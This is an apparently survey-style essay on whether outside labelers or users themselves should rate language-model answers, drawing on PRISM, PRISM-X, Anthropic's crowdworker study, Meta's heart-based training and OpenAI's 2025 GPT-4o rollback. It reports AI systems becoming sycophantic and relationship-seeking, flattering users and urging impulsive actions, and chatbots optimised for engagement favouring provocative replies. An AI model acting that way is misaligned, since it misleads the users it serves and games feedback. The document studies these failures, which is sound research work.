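The outsider often doesn't know the purpose of a request, even when they are an expert in the same profession. In *Roleplay-doh* (2024), counselors designed AI patients to practise on and wrote principles for how the patients should behave. The researchers compared versions with and without the principles. The counselors who had created the patients saw a larger improvement from the principles than five outside counselors did. The outside counselors agreed little on which patient was better, with alphas between 0.046 and 0.232. For one patient, two of them noticed that the simpler version resolved its problems too quickly, yet one of the two still preferred it. The creator of that patient had wanted it to talk as an actual person would.

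The user and the outsider can also differ in prior knowledge. Whether a reply is too short depends on what the user knew before asking, which may explain some of the eight complaints about short replies in the Chinese study. A two-sentence summary of an encyclopedia article teaches nothing to a student who has read the article, but it can look like a good answer to an outsider who has never thought about the subject.

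Some of the context is missing from the transcript or easy to overlook in it. The two users who complained of slow replies had to wait for them, while the outsiders could read on without a pause. The worker with the tax papers had to decide how to respond to each of the model's jokes as it came, while the outsiders could look back over the whole exchange.

Even an outsider who knew everything about the task might not know the user's taste, but the user's earlier choices give some evidence of it. In *FrankenReport* (2026), users chose among three drafts of each section of a report and explained their choices. A language model given a summary of a user's choices and reasons from other reports picked that user's favourite draft 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. InstructGPT's labelers had no such history for the customers whose prompts they read.

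A developer could give labelers some of this information by asking customers to state their purpose and what they already know when they submit a prompt. But the graduate students' trouble with technical wishes suggests that this works best when the labeler resembles the customer.

### Clear requests and checkable answers

A defender of outside labelers could object that these experiments focus on emotional talk, opinions and personality, where anyone would expect outsiders to struggle. Many requests to a language model have answers that are easier to judge. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and one answer is Sydney, the labeler can tell it is wrong without knowing why the person asked.

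*Online vs Offline* considers even automatic evaluation adequate for the more objective qualities. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 predict people's choices between chatbot answers in PRISM, a collection of feedback from people in 75 countries. When GPT-4 was confident, it was right 90% of the time given the person's full profile and 88% given only their religion. The profile mattered little because one answer was often better for nearly anyone. On the survey questions, by contrast, the number of confident predictions fell from 480 with the full profile to 10 with only religion.

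An outsider can even be a better judge than the user on matters of fact. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) describes users who solved crossword puzzles with help from several models. They rated TextDavinci as significantly more helpful than the others, but it led to significantly more correct letters in only one of five puzzles. On another puzzle, users did worse with its help. The researchers suspect that users found its confident, fluent misinformation helpful, an error that an outsider with the solution would have noticed. Dong and colleagues treat a person's own answer as correct by definition, which is sensible for opinions but not for judging whether a model's help was useful.

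The reply has limits even for ordinary information requests. The users in the Chinese study were looking things up, and the complaint they stated most often in the 33 worst mismatches was about length, which a fact-check wouldn't catch. Outsiders' sense of which cases are clear is also only a rough guide, given the 71.4% on the survey questions. In the conversations that Numaya and colleagues collected, outsiders' ratings barely tracked users' ratings even for consistency, which a careful reader could seemingly check. That result may mean little, because users gave nearly all the conversations high marks for consistency, leaving few differences to detect.

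When both answers are correct and relevant, the labeler still has to judge how much detail the user needs or which tone the user would welcome. The experiments give little reason to trust an outsider's guess on these questions.

### From ratings to a trained model

A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so it can still learn what users prefer when outsiders sometimes misjudge it. Suppose every user would prefer answer A to answer B, and 71% of outsiders choose A. The best-fitting score difference is ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.90 in favour of A. Training then moves the policy towards the answer users prefer, though less strongly than their own labels would have.

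Misses do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of case, as in the example of the staff list sorted by seniority. Outsiders could agree with users on most comparisons and still regularly prefer brief answers that users find useless, and the reward model would then rank those answers wrongly. An agreement rate of 71% doesn't show whether the misses are scattered or concentrated. The 29 overly lenient verdicts out of 33 suggest some concentration, but they come from a handpicked set of extreme cases.

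Chu and colleagues came closest to training on both kinds of label. They fitted simple statistical models that used grades for single replies to predict which of two conversations the same user had found more satisfying. The models were right 65% to 70% of the time with outsiders' grades and 86% to 88% with the user's own. The comparison favours users somewhat, because they graded the conversation right after grading its replies, in the same mood and with the same habits. The models were used only to predict satisfaction, not as the reward for training a policy.

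None of the other experiments described here trained one reward model on users' labels and another on outsiders' labels for the same answers. They measure how much the labels differ, but not how differently the resulting policies would behave. Their rates also don't transfer directly to InstructGPT, whose labelers ranked answers to a single prompt. Grading a 20-message conversation is a different and probably harder task because, as Numaya and colleagues point out, two outsiders may base their grades on different messages.

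## Raters who judge answers to their own questions

People who rate answers to their own questions know what they meant to ask, which saves a developer much of the guesswork. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collected such ratings in 2022 from paid crowdworkers who chatted with its models. Academic researchers collected them internationally in 2023 for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, about a third of PRISM's participants returned to try models trained on the dataset's ratings, including the ones they had given.

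### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had a crowdworker type a message, read two replies and choose one. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. For about 118,000 comparisons, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For about 44,000 others, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and picked the more harmful reply.

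The researchers didn't want to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let workers interpret the words as they saw fit. But in a page of detailed instructions, they told workers to ask themselves whether a reply was "a thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help them or to find out what they needed. Anthropic's workers had asked for the help themselves, so they didn't have to imagine being the customer to answer a question like this, as OpenAI's labelers did.

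In one example from the instructions, a worker asked what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta would cost. A reply quoting $317 was terrible, because the model had no access to prices. A good reply admitted this, and a better one added that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars. Workers were supposed to distrust statistics and web links and never reward a falsehood. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking in practice, and workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work.

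Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where the researchers invited people in the United States with a good record. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote well and varied their subjects, because they thought these people would also be better judges of replies. These workers and others hired through Upwork formed a group of about 30, and the researchers advised them daily in a chat channel.

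Unlike OpenAI, Bai and colleagues did not select workers for agreement with the researchers. When they later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance as the summarization figures were, this is (0.63 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.26, about half the 0.54 that OpenAI's researchers and labelers reached in 2020. Bai and colleagues called their agreement with the workers poor but suspected that these comparisons were harder than usual.

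The low rate could mean that the workers were careless, or it could reflect that the researchers were outsiders to these conversations, since outsiders often disagree with the person who asked. The largest reward model, trained only on workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, which suggests that a good part of the disagreement was individual error. This result would be surprising if the workers had shared a standard quite different from the researchers', because the model would have learned it.

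The researchers also had workers review one another's conversations and found that agreement between writer and reviewer was a bad guide to quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, it got harder to say which reply was better, so people who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. A developer who dismissed workers for low agreement would have lost some of the most interesting conversations.

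### Why a paid conversation partner is not an end user

One example in Anthropic's instructions is a request for advice on introducing a new dog to the family cat. Someone who has both animals will know within a week or so whether the advice works, but a worker who made up the situation can only judge whether the advice sounds sensible, much as an outsider would.

In a message to its regular workers, Anthropic also suggested having the model summarize a text in exactly two bullet points, asking it whether it had a family, and posing nonsense questions such as why machine screws are important when cooking pasta. It hoped the model would learn to contradict the nonsense questions. A worker who asks about the screws already knows the answer and is testing the model. The worker's choice of reply then reflects Anthropic's wish for a model that corrects false premises, a wish the worker may well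 share.

Pay and the push for variety may both have made the workers' conversations less like those of end users. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations, and its workers supplied 80% to 85% of the regular group's comparisons in a typical week. An end user may need help with the same dull spreadsheet every day, but the researchers generally discouraged repetition and thought that experienced workers might have drifted toward esoteric subjects as a result.

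In the conversations meant to provoke harm, workers asked for the opposite of what they were supposed to want from the model. A worker with no wish to rob a bank might ask for help robbing one, then mark the more harmful reply so that training could steer the model away from it. Writing the prompt gave the worker no special knowledge of what a good answer would be.

Some of the other requests were surely real, since workers could discuss anything that interested them. One with a new dog, for example, may have asked about it. The paper describes no way to tell these conversations from the invented ones. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness predicted workers' choices with well-calibrated probabilities. They expected this to hold for other people only "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey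 about their backgrounds, 19 were white and none was 55 or older.

### PRISM and its personal constitutions

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) gave raters no guidelines. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid research. These included a sample of 300 from the United Kingdom and another from the United States, each matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, though some imbalance remained. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

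The raters began with a survey about their background, their use of language models and their values. It also asked them to write instructions that an AI should follow no matter what anyone asked of it, and to say which behaviour they didn't want to see. The researchers call these instructions a "constitution". Common themes were factual accuracy, professionalism, a human manner and avoiding harm.

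Participants also rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89. Ratings for whether it should reflect their own values averaged 54 and were spread across the scale. These importance ratings correlated only weakly with how participants later rated the same qualities in conversation, so a developer who trained a model on the constitutions might get a different result from one who used the conversation ratings.

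Each participant then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. After their opening prompt, they saw answers from up to four of 21 models and rated each by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it, so that participants wouldn't try to match earlier numbers. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which supplied two answers at each later turn.

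Each participant wrote the prompt, judged the answers and decided what made one better. The researchers still influenced what people asked about. People free to choose any topic asked more about recipes, travel and popular culture, while those asked to raise a controversial topic more often brought up abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Someone who asks about abortion because a study calls for a controversial topic may care deeply about it, but may not have wanted a chatbot's answer.

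### How the choice of raters changes the winner

Kirk and colleagues used 8,011 conversations to test how the ranking of 21 models changed with who did the judging. They ranked the models by how often each received a higher rating than the others it appeared with, giving more credit for beating strong rivals. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when they counted only US participants' ratings. A small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among participants from Africa, and one of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among those from Asia. Rankings also varied by subject. Zephyr, another small model, did very well on controversial topics but not in open conversation, and the reverse was true of Anthropic's Claude 2.

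These were the largest moves among many groups and models, so chance probably exaggerates them. Even random samples of 100 participants produced quite different orders among the top ten. Better evidence that people differ is that ratings varied from person to person even when several participants happened to ask about the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

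In a further experiment, the researchers simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups at random, varying their size and composition, found the model each group rated highest on average, and calculated how satisfied other people would be with it. Smaller groups more often chose a model that the wider population liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 men also did worse for the population as a whole than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Whatever level of average satisfaction was set as the target, the groups of men were no more likely to choose a model that reached it.

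Groups of 100 white participants were an exception. They seemed to choose better for the US population overall than representative groups did, but they left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the all-white groups were better judges.

Even the model that US participants were most likely to put first came first in only 45% of the opening turns in which they rated it. That is well above the 25% expected by chance among four answers, but people preferred another answer more than half the time. So when a developer fits one reward model to many people's first-person ratings, each rating may reliably reflect what the rater wanted, but the combined score is a compromise that many of those people would not have chosen.

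### Training on people's own ratings

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would be happier with a model trained on their own ratings. In September 2025, the researchers invited PRISM's participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. The researchers had used PRISM's ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that had already been through Meta's own preference training.

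They trained the first version on everyone's ratings together with DPO, the method that does without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is implied by how much more likely the policy makes it than the starting model did:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Training uses this score in the same Bradley-Terry loss used to fit a reward model, so the policy learns to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

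The second version adapts to individuals. The researchers gave each participant ten artificial tokens, which are sets of numbers placed before the prompt as if they were words. A participant's tokens are a weighted mixture of components that all participants share, so that the model doesn't have to learn each person from nothing. It learns the components and each person's weights together with its own parameters by minimizing

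−α · ln sigmoid(r_u(chosen) − r_u(rejected)) − (1 − α) · ln sigmoid(r₀(chosen) − r₀(rejected))

Here r_u is the score when the model receives participant u's tokens, and r₀ is the score with a generic set. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much training concentrates on the individual. The generic tokens let the model serve people who have never rated anything.

The researchers compared both versions with the unmodified Llama and with Llama models whose instructions included a description of the participant. For some participants, the description contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. For others, it also included a profile that GPT-4o wrote from their earlier ratings, conversations and stated preferences.

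Each participant spoke with all four models over four rounds, without knowing which model was which. Three rounds repeated the kinds of conversation in PRISM, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In each round, the participant wrote one prompt, picked the best of the four answers, and then talked with every model for at least two minutes in total. Finally, participants ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a week's subscription.

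| Model | Best opening answer | Rating, compared with unmodified Llama | Weekly price, compared with unmodified Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both trained models clearly beat the unmodified one, including in the conversations about wellbeing, a subject PRISM had not covered. The pooled model, which had no information about who was asking, gained 4.33 points in ratings, about three quarters of the individual model's gain of 5.78. The difference of about 1.5 points was statistically significant, but the two models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first.

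Kirk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small gap. People may share many preferences, and the pooled model may also adapt to individuals indirectly, because different people ask different things and their prompts therefore contain some information about them. Returning participants might well have asked about the same subjects as in 2023, which would have helped the pooled model. The researchers caution that they tested the written descriptions with small models and basic instructions, and that the method probably works better with the best commercial systems.

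The experiment comes close to testing first-person training, since people judged models trained on their own ratings. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on outsiders' ratings of the same answers, so the trained models' lead over Llama could come from the raters having asked the questions, or just from additional training on a large and varied set of preferences.

### What people rewarded

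The trained models wrote longer opening answers, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified Llama and 262 for the models with written descriptions. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant chose an answer by 1.57. Once the researchers allowed for length, the individually trained model kept a significant advantage over Llama, while much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared. Length also accounted for much of the poor performance of the models with written descriptions.

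Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 score every model's side of the conversations from 1 to 10 for several traits. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity. With length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.25 higher for sycophancy, and 1.11 higher for relationship-seeking.

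Multiplying each trait's increase by its association with ratings gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. This is only a rough guide to what drove the ratings, because the associations may not be causal. Still, the largest contribution comes from specificity, which most people would want more of. The increase in sycophancy fits the worry that Lambert reports about having the same person ask and judge. But outside raters may also like flattering answers, and the study didn't include any outside raters. Participants rated the models within minutes, so the results can't show whether they would still welcome the flattery after a year.

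Participants also rated how acceptable they found different ways for a model to learn about them. On a 100-point scale, methods based on preferences they had deliberately expressed averaged 74.2, while methods that infer preferences from demographics, past chats or psychological traits averaged 52.5. Participants found the use of their chat history useful but felt that it gave them less control.

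### Simulated participants

Developers of personalized models often test them on simulated users because experiments with people are slow and expensive. To see how well simulated users substitute for real ones, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, constitution and description of their values. GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's four conversations in one version, and after holding conversations of its own in another.

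Both versions recovered the broad order of the four models, although the one given people's conversations reversed the two trained models. They were much worse at predicting individuals. The fair benchmark for this is how consistent people were with themselves. A participant's ratings and their ranking from the same round had the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

| | People | GPT-4o reading people's conversations | GPT-4o holding its own |
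|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite matches the participant's ranking | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Model in the first position ranked best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Model in the last position ranked best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Guessing would match the favourite 25% of the time, so the first simulation closed about a third of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency, and the second about a sixth. One reason they fell short, shown in the lower rows, is that GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever model came first. The researchers had randomized the order, so each position should have won about a quarter of the time.

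The simulated users also preferred familiar policy subjects such as universal basic income, while only people brought up abortion or immigration to the UK. The simulated users' messages were polished and wordy, and they flattered the model more, scoring 3.41 for sycophancy compared with 1.18 for people. They were most alike in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where people differed most from one another.

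When a real person became more flattering, the model's next reply tended to become more sycophantic, but when a simulated user did, the reply tended to become less so. A developer who relies on simulated users could therefore underestimate how much a person's flattery and a model's sycophancy reinforce each other. The simulation used GPT-4o with a written profile, which is a fairly basic method, and the researchers point to newer methods that may do better.

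### Ratings without a settled preference

Raters who judge answers to their own questions may still have no firm opinion about those answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rated prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful they were.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One participant typed "Hello" three times, received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the cases reflected no real opinion. In 14 others, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out. For example, someone gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which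 a reader could see as balanced or evasive. Four more looked like inattention or confusion about the task, including one in which a participant gave both 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt.

PRISM's participants saw several answers side by side, which may explain some of these scores. A plain greeting could have scored 100 next to poor alternatives and 10 next to better ones, and the participant's ranking might have been sensible in each case.

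It's also hard to say how common such reversals are. Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent scores for 136 of 683 pairs of similar PRISM items, or 19.9%. But in 71 of those 136 pairs the two answers were not identical, and the participants' task was to rate different answers differently. In an appendix, the researchers report a rate of 54.9% for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. Many of these may be rival answers to the same prompt, since four answers form six pairs and PRISM's 8,011 opening turns could supply up to 48,066 such pairs. The researchers acknowledge that their close reading of the 44 cases can't show how often people respond without a real opinion.

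The finding that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts comes from PluriHarms. There, one annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and gave a rewording of the same request 0. To measure inconsistency more generally, the researchers calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm, relative to that annotator's own baseline. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but the analysis gives them as the gap between the two halves.)

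Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them could look inconsistent on this measure. The flipped verdicts therefore don't show that the people removed had no preferences. The researchers also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. PluriHarms annotators judged prompts they hadn't written, so the 18.6% is not an estimate of what would happen with first-person ratings.

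The objection still weakens the case for first-person rating, but how much depends on what people do when they have no preference. Suppose 100 people ask the same question and compare answers A and B. Sixty of them have a real preference, and 48 of those want A. If the other 40 choose at random, A gets 68 votes and the best-fitting score difference is ln(68/32), or about 0.75 in A's favour. Without those 40 votes, it would be ln(48/12), or about 1.39, so the random choices shrink A's lead but don't reverse it. But if the 40 all pick B because it is longer, A gets only 48 votes and the reward model scores B higher.

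In PRISM-X, participants' general wishes were more consistent than their judgments of particular conversations. When shown the instructions they had written for an AI two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though nearly half made small edits. But in almost a third of rounds, participants gave their highest rating to one model and ranked a different one first.

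An invented request probably makes the problem worse. Someone who types "Hello" to get through a paid study may have no reason to prefer one answer to another, unlike someone who needs help because their dog and cat are fighting. None of these experiments tested whether people with a real need rate more consistently. Researchers could test this by having both groups judge the same answers twice. Anthropic used a simpler safeguard in 2022, recording how strongly workers preferred a reply and discarding the comparisons with the weakest preferences. This may remove some random choices, but it won't remove firm preferences for long or flattering replies.

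## Users' own feedback as a training signal

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and on April 28 it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too eager to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them into impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Unlike PRISM's participants, the people clicking these buttons had come with their own requests and were not paid to rate the answers.

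### The GPT-4o update

The rollout finished on Friday, and OpenAI spent the next two days watching usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. To limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt late that night, which is the set of instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took around 24 hours.

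OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory. A week after the rollout, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have helped tip the model into sycophancy. It believed the changes had collectively weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

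Changes that look harmless when tested separately can cause a failure when combined. Suppose a candid answer's total reward is 1 point higher than a flattering answer's, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in the flattering answer's favor. The candid answer still scores 0.6 higher after any one change and 0.2 higher after any two, but after all three the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI didn't publish its weights. It also didn't say what its primary reward signal consisted of, so the incident may not be a case of users' judgments overriding labelers'.

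OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new model with those of users on the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no deployment test for it. The company launched the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

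The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should do well on these tests whether or not its answers have improved, so they were a poor check on the new reward signal.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed.

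### What a click records

A thumbs-up records a user's approval of an answer at that moment, but not the intent behind the request or what the user will endorse later. Suppose a user pastes in an angry letter of resignation and asks whether it is ready to send. The model replies that the letter is brave and powerful, and the user clicks thumbs-up. The user may have wanted to find out whether the letter would do any harm, and after two months without work may wish the model had suggested waiting until morning.

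A user's immediate reaction, what they wanted and their later judgment often agree. If a spreadsheet formula doesn't work, the user dislikes it, didn't want it and won't value it later. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The three are more likely to differ when the honest answer is unwelcome. A writer who hears that their novel's first chapter is dull may click thumbs-down, then rewrite the chapter and be glad of the advice.

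When users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, the same person writes the prompt, judges the answer and, with no guidelines to follow, decides what counts as a good one. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore comes closer to reflecting the person the answer is for than one trained on labelers' rankings. But it learns what earns that person's approval, and the developer still decides how much weight to give approval relative to everything else.

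*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions, and examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users had a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. Where the distortion appeared to have happened, the share was well below average for value judgments and actions but above average for beliefs.

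One explanation is that people who act on bad advice often notice the consequences, while people who have acquired a false belief don't know it is false. If so, asking users again later would catch only some bad answers, because people who are still mistaken would keep endorsing them. However, the comparison is between different conversations rather than the same people over time, and it includes only people who chose to click.

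### Replies, hearts and return visits

Researchers working on BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, had already found that a behavioural signal can reward the wrong thing. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) judged 3.1 million of the chatbot's messages by what the person did next. One version of their method counted a message as good if the person replied at all, another if the reply had at least 20 words, and another if it had at least five words and sounded joyful. They trained a classifier to predict each signal, had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies at a time, and picked the one the classifier scored highest.

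| Signal used to pick replies | Lead over the original model | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The person replied | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The reply had 20 or more words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The reply was joyful and had 5 or more words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the share of comparisons the new replies won minus the share they lost. Pang and colleagues suggested that choosing replies that keep people talking had favoured provocative ones, because people who feel attacked may well answer back. They used crowdworkers to judge the comparisons and a language model to count the controversial and unfriendly replies, so even in this study the users did not judge whether their signals had improved the replies.

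Two years later, Meta trained a much larger model on the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from its assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that labelers who follow guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them at a higher rate on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of returning. But people who enjoy chatting with the assistant may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back, so this correlation doesn't show that hearts measure satisfaction with particular answers.

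Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. Hearts were most common in personal conversations with the assistant, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get one. They counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, including the many that must have satisfied people who never use the button.

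A reward model that perfectly predicts which answers get hearts can still favor an answer that pleases fewer people. Suppose a plain, complete answer pleases 90% of the people who read it, and one in 2,000 of those gives it a heart. A warmer but less complete answer pleases only 60%, but one in 500 of those gives it a heart. Out of a million readers, the plain answer gets 450 hearts and the warm one 1,200. The reward model correctly predicts more hearts for the warm answer, so training moves the policy toward it.

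Han and colleagues had reason to trust the heart model's predictions, because the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten versions of Meta's model. For training, they combined the heart model with two reward models trained on labelers' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. They gave the heart model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the weight of 0.1 increased the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 increased it by 28%.

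At a starting rate of one per 1,000 messages, the larger increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. This is weak evidence about the people who never press the button. Han and colleagues read the answers and found that the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Too much training on hearts produced repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The heart model also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, which users seldom reward. The researchers warned that the heart model, if used alone, would mainly favour a positive tone, and they thought the weight of 0.1 gave a better balance.

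### Learning from the next message

A user who doesn't rate an answer may still reply "shorter, please". Unlike a thumbs-down, such a reply shows the developer what was wrong with the answer.

The crudest way to use users' feedback is to look for keywords. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), words such as "incorrect" or "redo" in the user's next message lower the reward, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" raise it. This takes little compute, but a polite person may write "thanks" before giving up on the model.

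*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the whole message. In its example, a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. The method then calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen the complaint beforehand. For word i of answer y, the training signal is

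log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)

where x is the conversation so far and o is the complaint. A word that becomes less likely once the model has seen the complaint gets a negative signal. Here that should apply to the superfluous words but not to the "yes", so training can correct one part of the answer and leave the rest alone. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

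Developers of shopping assistants can combine what users say with what they do. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses purchases as a reward and has a language model search users' later messages for missing requirements or changed preferences. A purchase is more of a commitment than a click, but it is also what the shop wants, and the customer may later return the item.

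Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed the most detailed of these methods, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They started by having GPT-4o classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests, and 27% were further attempts at an earlier request, with some feedback or clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback.

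The researchers then had a language model summarize each user's apparent preferences from past conversations. They call this summary a persona. In a sample of 5,000 users, about 60% seemed to want expert-level answers, and 24% seemed to want answers a beginner could follow.

User-guided rewrites start from a user message that contains feedback. If a user asks for more statistics, for example, the model revises its previous answer to add them, and the two answers become a training pair in which the revision is preferred. The researchers discard revisions that a reward model scores below the original and filter the rest for quality. They then train the policy with DPO, adding the persona to the prompt.

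User-based rewards are used for requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to the request, and an existing reward model scores them with the persona as part of its input. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the training pair. If the persona describes a user who likes numbers, answers with numbers should score higher.

WildChat's conversations were with ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues wanted to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without using ChatGPT's answers, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama generate replacement answers. The complaints in the training data were therefore written about ChatGPT's answers but now follow Llama's. Many complaints, such as requests for more detail, will fit Llama's answers well enough, but some presumably won't.

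To test the models, the researchers took the last five conversations of 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 decide which answer each user would have preferred, the new model's or ChatGPT's original. They trained the comparison models similarly, but without feedback or without personas.

| Model | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
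| Trained on rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Trained on rewards without the persona | 47.9% |
| Trained on rewards with the persona | 51.3% |

Feedback and personas both helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on them. Rewriting without the user's feedback gained 13.8 points, about 71% of the 19.5 points gained with it. For the rewards, the share was 15.4 of 18.8 points, or about 82%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following, the model trained with personas won 77.9% of comparisons and the one trained without them won 77.0%.

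Filtering mattered much more. Jin and colleagues report that rewrites guided by feedback gained 23.4 points with the quality filter but only 2.5 without it. Users' follow-ups included harmful requests and feedback that contradicted their earlier requests, so a reward model had to pick out the revisions worth learning from. The user supplies the complaint but never sees the revision, so they can't say whether it solved the problem.

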